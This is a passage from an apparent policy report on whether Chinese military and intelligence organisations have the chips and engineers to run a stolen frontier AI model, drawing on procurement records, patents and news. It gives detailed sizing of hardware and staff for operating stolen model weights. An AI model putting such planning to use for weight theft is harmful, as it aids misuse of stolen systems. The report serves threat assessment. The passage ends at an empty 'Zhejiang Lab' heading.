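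The complaints in military journals are similar. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 100 articles from 16 publications with PLA ties, dated January 2024 to July 2025. PLA writers worried about poor data, weak algorithms and commanders who did not understand AI well enough to question its advice. A shortage of engineers to run large models was not among the main themes. Some articles covered technical work, including ways to fine-tune models with few examples, so the military has researchers who can do parts of the job.

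It is unclear how deep this expertise goes. Cheung and Lau summarise research from a PLA artillery and air defence academy that considered DeepSeek's R1 too large for small unmanned vehicles and preferred the "more compact V3". DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further, so the two have the same number of weights. The academy's experts, or Cheung and Lau in summarising their work, may have confused the full models with the much smaller distilled versions that DeepSeek also released. A team that made this mistake when planning hardware for a stolen model would badly misjudge how many chips it needed.

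The PLA is trying to train more technical officers. In June 2025 it turned a college of the National University of Defense Technology into a separate university for the Information Support Force, the PLA arm that builds and runs military networks. The new university teaches ten subjects, including big data and intelligent vision, according to Wang and colleagues. Graduates could help fill the operators' posts within a few years. But engineers usually need practice on a model spread over hundreds of chips to learn how to repair one, and private companies and a few laboratories offer far more of that practice than a classroom does.

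There is even less public information about engineers at the Ministry of State Security. In March 2025, American prosecutors charged employees of the Chinese company i-Soon with hacking for the ministry and the police. If the charges are correct, the ministry hires contractors even for secret operations, so it might also hire them to run a stolen model. But running a trillion-weight model requires different skills from breaking into email accounts, and the ministry's usual contractors may not have them.

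### Borrowing people and using AI

None of this would necessarily stop a service with strong political backing. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with intelligence work. A service could ask Huawei or an AI company to lend it five engineers for a year instead of spending six months recruiting its own.

China has brought civilians into military projects before, though none of these precedents closely matches running a stolen frontier model. Liu reported in an older *South China Morning Post* article, *China’s military recruits private experts to work on defence technology projects*, that the PLA's Rocket Force had recruited civilian experts for the first time, some of them for missile development. *Harnessed Lightning* notes that the state had supplied people, equipment or money to many of the private firms that sell AI to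 the PLA. PLA researchers cited by Wang and colleagues propose sending soldiers to work temporarily on large civilian AI projects and bring the experience back. Wang and colleagues themselves expect the PLA to fill its gaps mainly by outsourcing or outside training.

Borrowing engineers would let a service keep the weights in its own building. To run one copy of the model or train an adapter, the service would need only a handful of people with rare skills, so borrowing could cover the whole shortage. Their employer would notice their absence but wouldn't have to know exactly why they had left. The arrangement would work least well when something broke that the borrowed engineers did not understand. At Huawei they could ask the colleague who wrote the relevant part of CANN, but while working for the service they would have to explain the fault without revealing details of the model.

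Running the model at large scale would strain the arrangement more. Taking ten or twenty of a small AI company's best programmers could delay its next model, which the state also wants. The engineers would also have to stay, because chips keep failing and software keeps changing. At that scale, it would be much simpler to order a company to run the model on its own machines, but this would give the company the weights, which the service wanted to avoid.

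AI could reduce the number of people needed. Besides writing and testing kernels, agents could read error logs, search unfamiliar code and draft tests, work that would otherwise take up much of the serving engineers' time. A non-expert supervised the agents that attacked HAWK, and an engineer might similarly use agents to manage kernels for a chip he or she had never programmed, as long as there was a reliable way to check the results.

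Agents would save more work on some tasks than on others. An agent cannot replace a failed power supply, and a service would be unwise to let it decide alone whether an intelligence assessment is sound. If agents halved the accelerator programming and serving work in the table, the team for one copy would need three to seven people instead of four to nine. The large service would still need 18 to 31, most of them operators and evaluators. Operators and evaluators are easier to recruit than kernel programmers, and companies like 100 Trust already sell much of what the operators do. These companies could also install the open-weight model that runs the agents.

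## What Chinese military and intelligence units are known to have

Borrowed engineers would still need accelerators. China publishes no inventory of the computing hardware its armed forces and intelligence services own, so outside researchers reconstruct it from procurement notices, patents and company records. They have fairly detailed evidence about the PLA's requests for Nvidia chips, little about its Huawei chips, and almost none about hardware at the Ministry of State Security.

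### 540 requests for named chips

The largest study comes from WireScreen, an American company that sells data on Chinese businesses. Its *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) summarises analyst John Costello's review of more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. More than 540 records named a specific accelerator model. Nvidia's A100 appeared in 177 of these and the A800 in 70, together nearly half of the total. The newer H100 appeared in 58 and the H800 in 17. Nvidia made the A800 and H800 as slower versions of the A100 and H100 to comply with American export rules, but Washington restricted them too in October 2023.

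The buyers came from every major branch of the PLA and kept asking for Nvidia chips after each new round of restrictions. The controls caused failed tenders and shortages. According to The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026), Costello estimated that the military took about a year to adapt. Units lowered their technical requirements and turned to new suppliers. Some were shell companies with a single employee, and others had switched from food trading to selling accelerators in one day. Such firms can deliver servers but can't provide much technical support for the software that serves a model.

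The 540 records cannot be converted into a chip count because one record may cover a single card or a whole cluster, and a buyer whose tender fails may advertise it again, creating a second record. If each of the 322 records naming the four models above were a separate order for one eight-chip server, the orders would total about 2,600 chips, somewhat more than DeepSeek used for its entire public service in February 2025. But those orders would be spread over six years and many units that do not share their machines.

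### Purchases by the Cyberspace Force

In Costello's records, the Cyberspace Force bought more American AI technology than any other service branch. Several of the published examples date from before April 2024, when its units still belonged to the Strategic Support Force.

The Wire China, a business news site, describes two small purchases from 2022. A signals intelligence unit in Nanjing awarded a design institute a construction contract worth 2.56 million yuan ($354,000) that included four Nvidia workstations. A unit in Guangdong province chose Sitonholy, a Tianjin company that was then an "elite partner" of Nvidia, to supply data-processing accelerators for 780,000 yuan (about $117,000). The US Commerce Department sanctioned Sitonholy in 2024 for acquiring American goods to support the PLA's modernisation.

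In January 2024 a cyber unit in Beijing asked for four servers with A100 chips that had to run hashcat, a program that cracks passwords by trying huge numbers of guesses. Costello told The New York Times that the unit might also train an AI system to hack. The servers may be less suitable for a large model than one would expect from their chips. In password cracking, each chip can test guesses independently, so the buyer has little reason to pay for the fast connections that a model split between servers needs.

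Another cyber unit bought A100s and A800s in 2023, together with security equipment from Cisco, Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet and Juniper. WireScreen interprets the purchases as equipment for a range for practising attacks, which is plausible because many Western networks use these American brands. A stolen model with strong hacking skills would be useful at such a range, which would already have the accelerators.

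The Cyberspace Force also has an institute that designs its own processors, the Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology. After the export controls of 2022 and 2023, the institute had trouble buying American AI technology and had to readvertise some failed purchases in a different form. But Tom's Hardware's *China Builds Exascale Supercomputer with 19.2 Million Cores* identifies it as the developer of the Sunway processors, and reports that it and the National Supercomputing Center in Wuxi kept building supercomputers despite sanctions.

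A core is only a small part of a chip, so the 19.2 million cores are not comparable with 19.2 million accelerators. Sunway machines also need their own software, so engineers would have to write new kernels for a stolen model, with much less public code to start from than on Nvidia or even Ascend chips. But an institute that designs processors presumably employs people who can program them, so it may be one of the few places inside the armed forces with accelerator programmers, who are hard to recruit. It is not publicly known whether a cyber unit could reserve time on one of these supercomputers for a secret project.

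### From requests to copies

Georgetown's CSET has published further examples from its own collection of PLA notices. McFaul and Bresnick describe a May 2025 notice in which a PLA research laboratory asked for sixteen H100s, and a July 2025 notice for a server with H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market.

The table compares the memory of the hardware in these requests with the 865-gigabyte V4-Pro download. The totals are based on eight chips per server, with 80 gigabytes on each A100 and H100 and 96 on each H20, and four 48-gigabyte cards per workstation. These assumptions are generous, since the published accounts give the number of chips only for the H100s. The Guangdong total is based on a single A100 server. Its 780,000 yuan would hardly have bought more, since the largest contract in WireScreen's data, for a university cluster, works out at about 835,000 yuan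 per server.

| Buyer | Request | Memory | Copies of V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber unit in Nanjing, 2022 | four Nvidia workstations | 0.77 TB | none |
| Cyber unit in Guangdong, 2022 | accelerators for 780,000 yuan | 0.64 TB | none |
| Cyber unit in Beijing, January 2024 | four A100 servers | 2.56 TB | two |
| PLA research laboratory, May 2025 | sixteen H100s | 1.28 TB | one |
| PLA buyer, July 2025 | one H20 server | 0.77 TB | none |

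All five would have room for V4-Flash, the smaller model. None could comfortably run the hypothetical closed model with five trillion weights, which at four bits would fill 2.5 of the Beijing unit's 2.56 terabytes and leave almost no working memory. Kimi K3, at 1.4 terabytes, would be slightly too big for the sixteen H100s.

Nvidia's A100, introduced in 2020, also lacks hardware for the eight-bit number format that V4 uses, so engineers would have to convert the weights during the calculation. It reads its memory less than half as fast as an H200. The Beijing unit could probably use V4-Pro to answer an analyst team's questions, but slowly and after some programming.

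The H100 request is the most informative because the laboratory named the models it wanted to run, "DeepSeek-70B" and Alibaba's Qwen-32B, for research on modelling the electromagnetic and infrared characteristics of objects. DeepSeek-70B is probably one of the small distilled models that DeepSeek released alongside R1. At 16 bits per weight, the two models together take up about 204 gigabytes and would fit on three H100s. The laboratory asked for 16, which makes more sense if it wanted to train the models. By the rule of 16 bytes per weight, full fine-tuning of a model with 70 billion weights takes 1.12 terabytes, the memory of 14 H100s, which leaves two for working memory.

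The same sixteen chips could hold one copy of V4-Pro and serve perhaps 15 to 20 coding agents, so a stolen model could be useful to a laboratory this size. But none of the published requests from operational units comes close to the 360 or so H200s that 500 agents need. The units also bought their chips for other jobs, and to run a stolen model they would have to split the chips with those jobs or stop doing them.

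### Renting instead of buying

PLA bodies also rent computing power. In July 2024, according to McFaul and Bresnick, a unit asked for 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer and required that the supplier be able to provide Nvidia V100 or A100 accelerators. A core-hour is one hour's use of a single processor core, so 10 million would keep about 18 servers with 64 cores each busy for a year. Core-hours normally measure the use of ordinary processors, so the figure doesn't show how many accelerators the unit expected.

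In a second rental, the Joint Logistics Support Force, the branch that handles supplies and transport, awarded a 20-million-yuan ($2.8 million) agreement for accelerator time to Paratera, a listed company that rents out computing power. At $2 per chip-hour, the price DeepSeek used for its own H800s, that would buy 1.4 million chip-hours, or about 160 chips for a year. If the chips were as fast as H200s, this would be enough for more than a hundred attempts at a problem like the HAWK attack. The agreement would provide far more computing power than any purchase in the table.

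Renting suits ordinary military work because nothing crosses a border. The chips stay in a commercial data centre and the unit sends its jobs there, as WireScreen points out. But to make up for its shortage of chips this way when running a stolen model, the unit would have to load the weights onto the company's machines, which it presumably wanted to avoid. The exception would be if it could rent whole servers and have them moved to its own building.

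### The models that units ask for

PLA notices increasingly name commercial models. A Reuters investigation carried by the Taipei Times (2025) found a dozen PLA tenders from that year that indicated the use of DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Qwen. By 2026 the notices named a wider range of models. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on China collected further examples in a joint report in November 2026, which Prokerala's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarises.

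The earliest, from October 2024, is a notice for Zhipu's GLM models on a military office network, where users could adapt them locally. A January 2026 notice was for the servers of an "intelligent command information system", on which developers could use DeepSeek and Qwen. A notice of 2 July was for either model to help write medical records and assist with clinical decisions. Another, dated 10 July, specified DeepSeek on a cyber range in the same words as the Anhui notice, so it may concern the same project.

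In May 2026, the military sought to run models from DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot (Kimi) and MiniMax on an internal network with no internet connection, and planned to use them to develop software and AI agents. Of the known projects, this is the closest to what a service would need to run a stolen model, which it would also want to keep on an isolated network. If the project chose V4-Pro and the trillion-weight Kimi K2, the two would take up about 1.4 terabytes at roughly four bits per weight. Storing the weights alone would fill ten H200s, more than one server holds, and running the models would require additional memory. Whoever built this system would own enough hardware to run a copy of a stolen model of similar size, and would have staff or contractors experienced with several model designs.

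It is unclear how much of this the PLA will get. The document was a request for comments, an early step in which a buyer asks suppliers for their views on its plans. It named model families rather than versions, and some families include models small enough to run on a single chip. PLA researchers have often chosen small models. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), an American study of AI in Chinese military intelligence, describes a 2024 project that adapted a 13-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama to analyse public information. At 16 bits per weight, that model takes up 26 gigabytes, about a thirtieth of the V4-Pro download.

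Haver judges that the PLA has probably bought generative AI for intelligence work, partly because a defence contractor claims to have supplied it with a DeepSeek-based model for open-source intelligence. In December 2024 a state-owned defence research institute applied for a patent on training a military model with reports from human agents, intercepted signals, satellite images and other intelligence. An earlier paper from the PLA's Academy of Military Science had warned that the armed forces lacked suitable training text and that using state secrets for training was difficult. Stealing a model would not solve either problem.

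The free Chinese models have also become good enough to weaken the case for stealing an older American one. The House Homeland Security Committee cites a September 2026 finding by an American developer that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. A cyber unit can legally download that model and ask for help using it. The unit would want a stolen model to be clearly better, and such a model may well be larger.

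### Gaps in the procurement evidence

Even an award shows only that a supplier agreed to deliver, and the published accounts do not confirm that Sitonholy's accelerators reached Guangdong. Costello told The New York Times that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military, which is a stronger claim than his records support.

Patents are better evidence that some units have the chips. In June 2025 the PLA Rocket Force University of Engineering applied for a patent on a system that finds targets in aerial or satellite images, and stated that it had trained the system on A100s. Reuters could not establish whether military researchers' A100s had entered China before or after the American ban. The date makes little difference to whether a unit could use them to run a stolen model, provided the chips still work.

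Secret purchases are a larger gap in the evidence. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, none of them classified. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments. The study could not determine whether any of the resulting systems entered service. Other researchers cannot easily check its examples, because the notices are no longer online and the study does not cite them individually.

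The PLA advertises some sensitive projects. One request in the collection sought AI for testing encryption methods and apparently named MISTY1, a cipher the Japanese government used until 2013. Probasco and colleagues suspect that the buyer wanted to read old intercepted messages as well as current ones. Another request concerned tests of quantum-resistant cryptography, the field of the HAWK attack. If units are willing to publish requests like these, the lack of a request from any cyber unit for several hundred accelerators is weak evidence that cyber units had not bought that many openly, but it is not evidence about projects the PLA classified from the start.

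AI hardware can also be bought through contracts for other things. People looking for AI purchases would not normally open a building contract like the one in Nanjing, and a search by chip name finds it only if the buyer names the chip. Buyers often asked suppliers to put Nvidia accelerators inside servers from approved Chinese brands such as Sugon or Inspur. *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) lists this disguise among its main findings. A server recorded only by its Chinese brand may therefore contain American accelerators, Huawei accelerators or none.

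Most purchases of Ascends are missing simply because neither study counted Huawei's products. WireScreen looked for chips under American export controls, and McFaul and Bresnick wrote about the PLA's access to American computing power, although they note that many notices require domestic technology.

### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia denies that the PLA depends on its products. A spokesperson told The Wire China that it was "silly" to suggest the PLA relied on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs", since China had enough domestic chips for all its military applications, "with millions to spare". Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo said in The New York Times that advanced AI systems typically run on networks of 100,000 chips or more, far beyond the quantities in the PLA's notices.

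The estimate of "a few dozen" chips is hard to reconcile with the requests. The sixteen H100s and the four Beijing servers alone could amount to 48 chips, and more than 300 records name the four restricted models. The estimate could still be right for deliveries, which nobody outside China can count. The comparison with 100,000 chips isn't relevant to a thief. Developers need clusters of that size to train frontier models or serve millions of customers, but a unit that already has the weights needs only 8 to 40 accelerators to run a first copy.

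Nvidia's claim about domestic chips is better supported. The defence contracts that Cheung and Lau traced to 100 Trust, which builds mainly on Ascends, allow a rough estimate of the numbers. If 20 million yuan of the contracts' value went on eight-chip Ascend servers at a million yuan each, the buyers would have 160 Ascends. The server price is a round figure that neither Huawei nor 100 Trust has confirmed. At 64 gigabytes per chip, 160 Ascends could hold ten copies of V4-Pro at about four bits per weight, or five at eight bits. The PLA would not have all the chips, because the customers also include a state-owned space company.

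Cheung also told Reuters that in 2025 the PLA made more use of contractors who claimed to rely entirely on domestic hardware. Reuters could not confirm the trend and did not see all of his tenders, but in its own review it found PLA affiliates asking for and using Huawei chips. So the PLA has almost certainly received some Ascend servers. The number is unknown, as is whether any went to the Cyberspace Force.

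SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to make millions of chips in 2026, but "millions to spare" is an exaggeration because Chinese companies were competing for them. Capacity's *DeepSeek V4 triggers scramble for Huawei AI chips* (2026) reported in April that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba were all trying to order the new Ascend 950 while production was already constrained. A military buyer would probably not have to wait behind them, because the state could tell Huawei whom to supply first, and even a thousand accelerators would be only 0.1 per cent of a million.

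Military researchers still want Nvidia chips, which is hard to explain if domestic ones will do. Reuters found 35 patent applications from the PLA's main technical university and seven defence-linked civilian universities that mentioned A100s, and 15 that mentioned Ascends. Habit and old equipment probably explain some of this, and the more mature software for Nvidia chips is likely to matter too. Rizzo told Reuters that using restricted products for military purposes would be a "nonstarter" without support, software or maintenance, but this underrates how much software is public. A unit could run SGLang and vLLM on Nvidia hardware without the company's help, though it would have to find its own spare parts.

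China may also make new Nvidia chips harder to get. Washington created a way to license H200 exports to China in December 2025, but Beijing has since ordered customs officers to intercept them at the border, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips, even post-Washington export controls*. A service planning to run a stolen model would therefore be safer assuming that it will have to use Ascend chips, which require more specialists.

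### The Ministry of State Security

No comparable record exists for the Ministry of State Security. None of the buyers WireScreen names in its summary belongs to the ministry. The ministry oversees partly independent state security departments nationwide, and some of its technical institutes work under other names, so searching public tenders for the ministry's name would miss much of what it buys.

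The best-documented of these institutes is the Beijing Institute of Electronics Technology and Application (BIETA). Thorne (2025) concludes in *BIETA* that the institute is almost certainly affiliated with the ministry and likely a front for its First Research Institute. BIETA's address is next to or inside what is almost certainly the ministry's headquarters compound. Thorne linked more than twenty people to the institute, at least three of whom were almost certainly or very likely ministry personnel. One of them, Wu Shizhong, had headed the ministry's science and technology bureau.

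BIETA has at least four laboratories, for communications, multimedia security, electromagnetic compatibility and integrated circuits. Much of its published research is on steganography, which hides messages or malicious code inside ordinary files. It also works on forensics, cryptography and software vulnerabilities. Its staff have some machine learning experience. In 2016 BIETA researchers co-authored a paper on recognising printed Uyghur text with a recurrent neural network, an older design for processing sequences. That work is far simpler than serving a model with a trillion weights, although BIETA has since had ample time to hire people who can do that.

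Thorne uses the institute to explain how the ministry supports its hackers. The centre develops tools and distributes them to the provincial departments and contractors who carry out the operations. If the ministry handled a stolen model the same way, a central institute could run it and give the provinces access over a secure network. This would protect the weights better than sending a copy to each department, but the institute would need more chips and round-the-clock operators to serve many users. Provincial departments could also send in their contractors' requests, which would spread knowledge of the model but not the weights.

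The ministry can also buy through other companies. BIETA's subsidiary, Beijing Sanxin Times Technology, has imported foreign software for steganography, network penetration and military simulation. BIETA itself gave work to NSFocus, a leading Chinese cybersecurity company, between 2013 and 2017. Front companies and suppliers like these could order a few servers without attracting attention. Thorne thinks the ministry's network of fronts is very likely vast, and public research has covered little of it.

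According to a November 2026 Press Trust of India report, carried by Deccan Chronicle as *China's Spy Agency Made Advanced AI Chips Priority* (2026), the ministry set up a working group under its head, Chen Yixin, to help Chinese companies acquire advanced chips and smuggle them into the country. The group also collects intelligence on the semiconductor industry and its supply chains. If the report is right, the ministry has access to a large illegal market. The Wire China cites an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organisation, that smugglers brought about 140,000 American chips into China in 2024. The ministry would need only a few dozen to run one copy of a large model.

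However, the report describes chips going to companies and gives no sign that the ministry kept any. This could mean that the state wants its scarce accelerators where experienced engineers already work, in which case the ministry might expect to use those companies' machines when needed. The ministry could equally have all the chips it wants and be helping industry as a separate task.

Only slightly more is known about the ministry's contractors. *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) discusses leaked files from GoLaxy, a Beijing company that claims to have worked for Chinese intelligence and military institutions. The claim calls for some caution because a company in that business has reason to advertise such clients. The evidence that state-linked hackers use large models is firmer. *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026), a Bloomberg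 story carried by Deccan Chronicle, reported that state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began handing routine tasks to AI and using it to write advanced malicious software. That does not establish which groups work for the ministry or whose computers run the model. A group could use DeepSeek's public service or run the model itself on rented servers or its own machines, and only running it themselves would give the group any practice for running a stolen model.

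No published source gives the ministry's number of accelerators, the location of any cluster, its computing budget or the name of any large model it runs on its own machines. Outsiders therefore can't tell a ministry with no suitable hardware from one whose front company quietly bought three servers of H200s, enough for one copy of a five-trillion-weight model at four bits. The House committees' report has a classified annex, and American intelligence agencies may know much more.

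## Defence universities and state laboratories

A service short of chips or engineers could turn to China's defence universities and state laboratories before turning to a company. Both employ machine-learning researchers, and a few of the laboratories have thousands of accelerators. The laboratories publish far more about their hardware than the Ministry of State Security does, mostly because they want credit for it.

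### Military and civilian universities

The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) is part of the armed forces and reports to the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA. Many of its staff and students are serving officers. The Cyberspace Force reports to the same commission, so it could pass a stolen model to NUDT without the weights leaving the military.

The "Seven Sons of National Defence" are civilian universities that grew up around the arms industry. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology runs all seven, including Beihang University in Beijing, Harbin Institute of Technology and Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an. They do classified research, but they also have civilian departments and students who will soon leave for private employers. An accelerator that one of them buys may go to a missile laboratory or to a business school.

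### Two H200s bought and sixteen rented

For the Reuters investigation *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*, Baptista (2026) reviewed 26 Chinese procurement and corporate records from that year. In one of the best-documented purchases, Northwestern Polytechnical's management school bought two H200s in October from a little-known local supplier for 874,700 yuan ($123,000). The university has been on the American trade blacklist since 2001, and Washington normally refuses licences for such buyers.

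The two chips together have 282 gigabytes of memory, enough for V4-Flash at four bits per weight with about half the memory left over. At eight bits, the model would need 284 gigabytes, two more than the chips have. The school would need five more H200s to load the V4-Pro download.

The university's cybersecurity school got access to much more hardware for almost the same money. In January it awarded two seven-month contracts, worth 441,700 and 441,000 yuan, for the use of servers with eight H200s each. The stated purposes were fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If each contract covered one server, the price was

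> 441,700 yuan ÷ (8 chips × about 5,110 hours) = about 11 yuan per chip-hour

or roughly $1.50. Another of Baptista's records lists older H800s at 10 yuan per chip-hour, which supports the assumption. Two servers per contract would make the H200s cheaper than half the older chip's price plus a little, which is hard to believe. A blacklisted university therefore seems to have paid an ordinary market rate, somewhat below the $2 that DeepSeek assumed for its own service.

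Buying made much less financial sense than renting. At 11 yuan an hour, the price paid for one H200 would rent another for about four and a half years. The owners of the rented servers presumably paid less for their chips, since otherwise the rent would take that long to cover the purchase price, even before electricity costs. A buyer might still pay more to keep its data in its own building, although a management school probably had more ordinary reasons for buying.

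Each rented server could hold one copy of V4-Pro and answer about 50 questions at once. The two contracts together provide about 82,000 chip-hours. By the lower estimate given earlier, that is enough for six attempts on the scale of the HAWK attack. With a fast connection between them, the servers could also hold Kimi K3 at four bits, but not the hypothetical model with five trillion weights.

The sixteen chips are also enough to train an adapter for a model of V4-Pro's size. The published accounts do not name the models the school trains, which may be far smaller. Its researchers are still practising the work a cyber unit would want done on a stolen model, and they know the subject well enough to judge the results.

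According to Baptista, the records give little information about where the servers are or where the chips came from, and the suppliers are obscure companies. The servers' location is a difficulty because the stolen weights would have to go onto somebody else's machines, as with the PLA's rentals. American rules for licensed H200 exports require safeguards against this kind of remote use by blacklisted bodies, but the rules took effect only in January, the month of the contracts, so the chips had probably entered China by another route.

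Northwestern Polytechnical also rented servers with eight A100s and eight A800s. In April one of its institutes bought computing services that required at least 24 A100s, for 375,000 yuan. With 80 gigabytes each, 24 of those chips could hold two copies of V4-Pro, with a little working memory left over. The institute wanted them to simulate structures and fluids.

### How little other universities buy

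The purchases that Baptista found elsewhere are just as small. The memory column below assumes the 80-gigabyte versions of the A100 and A800.

| Buyer | Chips | Price in yuan | Yuan per chip | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northwestern Polytechnical | 2 H200s | 874,700 | 437,000 | 282 GB |
| Shenzhen University | 3 H100s | 769,800 | 257,000 | 240 GB |
| Beihang University | 4 A800s | 489,000 | 122,000 | 320 GB |
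| Wuhan University of Technology | 4 A100s | 344,000 | 86,000 | 320 GB |
| Public institution in Shenzhen | 6 A100s | 484,800 | 81,000 | 480 GB |

All five purchases could run V4-Flash at four bits, and none could load V4-Pro. Only Northwestern Polytechnical and Beihang are among the Seven Sons.

At these prices, a university department could afford to run a copy of a large model if it chose older chips. Memory on an A100 costs about a third as much per gigabyte as on an H200. At Wuhan's price, sixteen A100s would cost 1.4 million yuan ($194,000), not including servers. They would hold V4-Pro with about 400 gigabytes to spare, but would run it slowly. Awards like these are also better evidence than the PLA's requests for bids, because they follow a legal check that the supplier can deliver.

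C4ADS, a Washington research organisation that traces illicit networks, examined Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. According to its report *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, universities and research institutions obtained at least 56 restricted American-designed chips, worth 11.9 million yuan ($1.7 million). With 80 gigabytes of memory each, the 56 chips could together hold five copies of V4-Pro. The buyers were spread across at least six cities, so no single institution is likely to have had enough chips for more than one or two copies.

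The count is a minimum, because buyers often hide Nvidia chips inside large orders with many products and suppliers. C4ADS argues that academic buyers use their status to justify imports and obscure ties to military and intelligence bodies. In two of its four published examples, a telecommunications institute received four A100s for managing communications, and a maritime university sought two A800s and ten gaming cards to operate a container terminal remotely. The other two involved networking equipment for a hospital's AI platform and a facial-recognition server for classrooms. The military connections in these examples are indirect. One university, for instance, had supplied a design institute owned by a state shipbuilder.

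### What NUDT knows about unfamiliar chips

C4ADS's examples do not include NUDT, but a search of university contracts could easily miss its purchases because the PLA buys through its own procurement system. Reuters' earlier count of patent applications mentioning A100s included NUDT's, so at least some of its researchers have used these chips, though the number it owns is unknown.

More is known about NUDT's engineers. Its Tianhe-1A became the fastest supercomputer in the world in 2010, and Tianhe-2 held first place from 2013 to 2015. When the US government stopped Intel from supplying accelerators for an upgrade in 2015, NUDT designed a replacement, the Matrix-2000, and the software to program it. Moving a stolen model to an unfamiliar chip requires similar skills, and few organisations outside the large companies have had as much practice.

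The university has also worked on large models. In 2022 its engineers described Merak, a program that automatically divides a model among many accelerator chips for training, and tested it on 64 of them with models of up to 20 billion weights. V4-Pro is 80 times as large as the largest of these, but some of the problems are the same, such as deciding which chip holds which layer and keeping every chip busy while others finish.

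The Tianhe machines would be poorly suited to running the model. A Matrix-2000 reads its memory at about 150 gigabytes per second, a thirtieth of an H200's speed. NUDT's newer processors are faster, but the university and the centres that use them have published less about these systems. NUDT could probably supply the four to nine people needed to run one copy, and would more likely use purchased Nvidia or Ascend servers than its own supercomputers.

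### Peng Cheng Laboratory

Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, by contrast, has a great many accelerators, all of them suitable for language models. The local government set up the laboratory in 2018, and it depends heavily on Huawei for its accelerators.

Peng Cheng Laboratory's first large machine, Cloud Brain II, went into service in stages. Shine's *Huawei, PCL build Cloud Brain II, a new era in AI* describes the first phase as a joint project using Huawei's Atlas 900 clusters. That phase had 100 petaflops of computing power, with 1,000 planned. A petaflop is a thousand trillion arithmetic operations per second. The laboratory planned to reach 1,000 with four Atlas 900s, according to Shenzhen Government Online. The clusters use the original Ascend 910 chip from 2019, which does about a quarter of a petaflop at 16 bits, so the full machine should have about 4,000 chips. Each chip has only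 32 gigabytes of memory.

Peng Cheng and Huawei used about half that number in 2021 to train PanGu-α, a model with 200 billion weights. Later that year, Baidu trained a 260-billion-weight model partly on the same machine. Neither model has a mixture-of-experts design, so PanGu-α, though old, needs about four times as much arithmetic per token as V4-Pro. Peng Cheng's engineers have been dividing large models among Ascend chips since before most Chinese companies tried.

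In July 2026 Cloud Brain II won a first prize at China's national science awards. *国产智算系统研制取得重大创新* (熊, 2026), a Shenzhen newspaper report, names Huawei, Peking University and Tsinghua University as partners and says the project produced a complete set of basic software for such machines. It also says the design guided 25 other computing centres and led companies such as iFlytek and China Mobile to build more than ten clusters of 10,000 Ascends each. Award announcements tend to overstate influence, but if even half of this is right, a service looking for people who know Peng Cheng's methods could find them in many places.

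### Is Cloud Brain III finished?

The laboratory's next machine, Cloud Brain III, is far larger. In November 2023 the laboratory's director, Gao Wen, announced that it would use the Ascend 910C and reach up to 16,000 petaflops, according to Caixin's *State-Backed Lab Picks Huawei Chip to Power Mega AI Computer in China* (2023). It was still incomplete in June 2026, when *深圳“鹏城云脑Ⅲ”存储性能登全球榜首* (2026), from the Chinese financial news agency 财联社, gave 16,000 petaflops as the figure for the finished system.

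According to 睿思网's *鹏城云脑Ⅲ”10000P国产算力上线试运行* (2026), a post on a Chinese finance portal, 10,000 petaflops of Pengcheng Cloud Brain III entered trial operation in October while construction continued. That would be five-eighths of the planned capacity. The post is weak evidence for such a large installation, but it is consistent with the June report.

The number of chips in Peng Cheng's Cloud Brain III can be estimated from a separate Ascend 910C system that belongs to Shenzhen's city government. Global Times' *Shenzhen powers up new intelligent computing cluster* (2026) puts that system's capacity at 11,000 petaflops from "more than 10,000" cards, or at most 1.1 petaflops each. Other published ratings for the 910C are closer to 0.8. At those two values, the working part of Cloud Brain III has between 9,100 and 12,500 chips, and the finished machine would have between 14,500 and 20,000.

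Either number is far more than a single copy needs. *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026) also reports that the team used about 1,000 such chips to train all of V4-Pro's weights in June. At the speed Zuo and colleagues measured on Huawei's 384-chip machine, about 1,000 chips could generate as many tokens as DeepSeek's whole public service did in February 2025. Processing users' prompts would take more chips, and V4-Pro is slower than the model they tested, but Peng Cheng could plausibly run a national service on less than half of its machine.

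The June report was mainly about storage. Cloud Brain III had taken first place in IO500, a ranking of how fast supercomputers read and write files. Fast storage helps with training, which regularly saves the model's state, but it matters less for inference because the weights stay in the chips' memory once loaded.

Peng Cheng also runs a large cyber range, which a cyber service would value. The range is led by Fang Binxing, widely known as the father of China's internet censorship system. The PLA unit in Anhui that wanted DeepSeek on a range had to ask suppliers for one. Peng Cheng has both the range and the accelerators, so it could test a stolen model's hacking skills without involving another institution.

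The laboratory has thousands of staff, counting doctoral students and professors who also hold university posts. Gao Wen himself teaches at Peking University. A large service needs perhaps 23 to 42 specialists, so the laboratory is unlikely to be short of people. But joint appointments are awkward for secret work, because people who spend half the week at a university have colleagues and students there who expect to hear about their research.

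Huawei would be harder to keep out. It supplied Peng Cheng's processors and clusters and much of the software, and its engineers helped train the laboratory's best-known model. Peng Cheng could probably load and run a stolen model without help if it resembled DeepSeek's. But if an unusual operation ran slowly or gave wrong results on the 910C, the laboratory's engineers would have strong reasons to call Huawei's chip designers.

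### Zhejiang Lab

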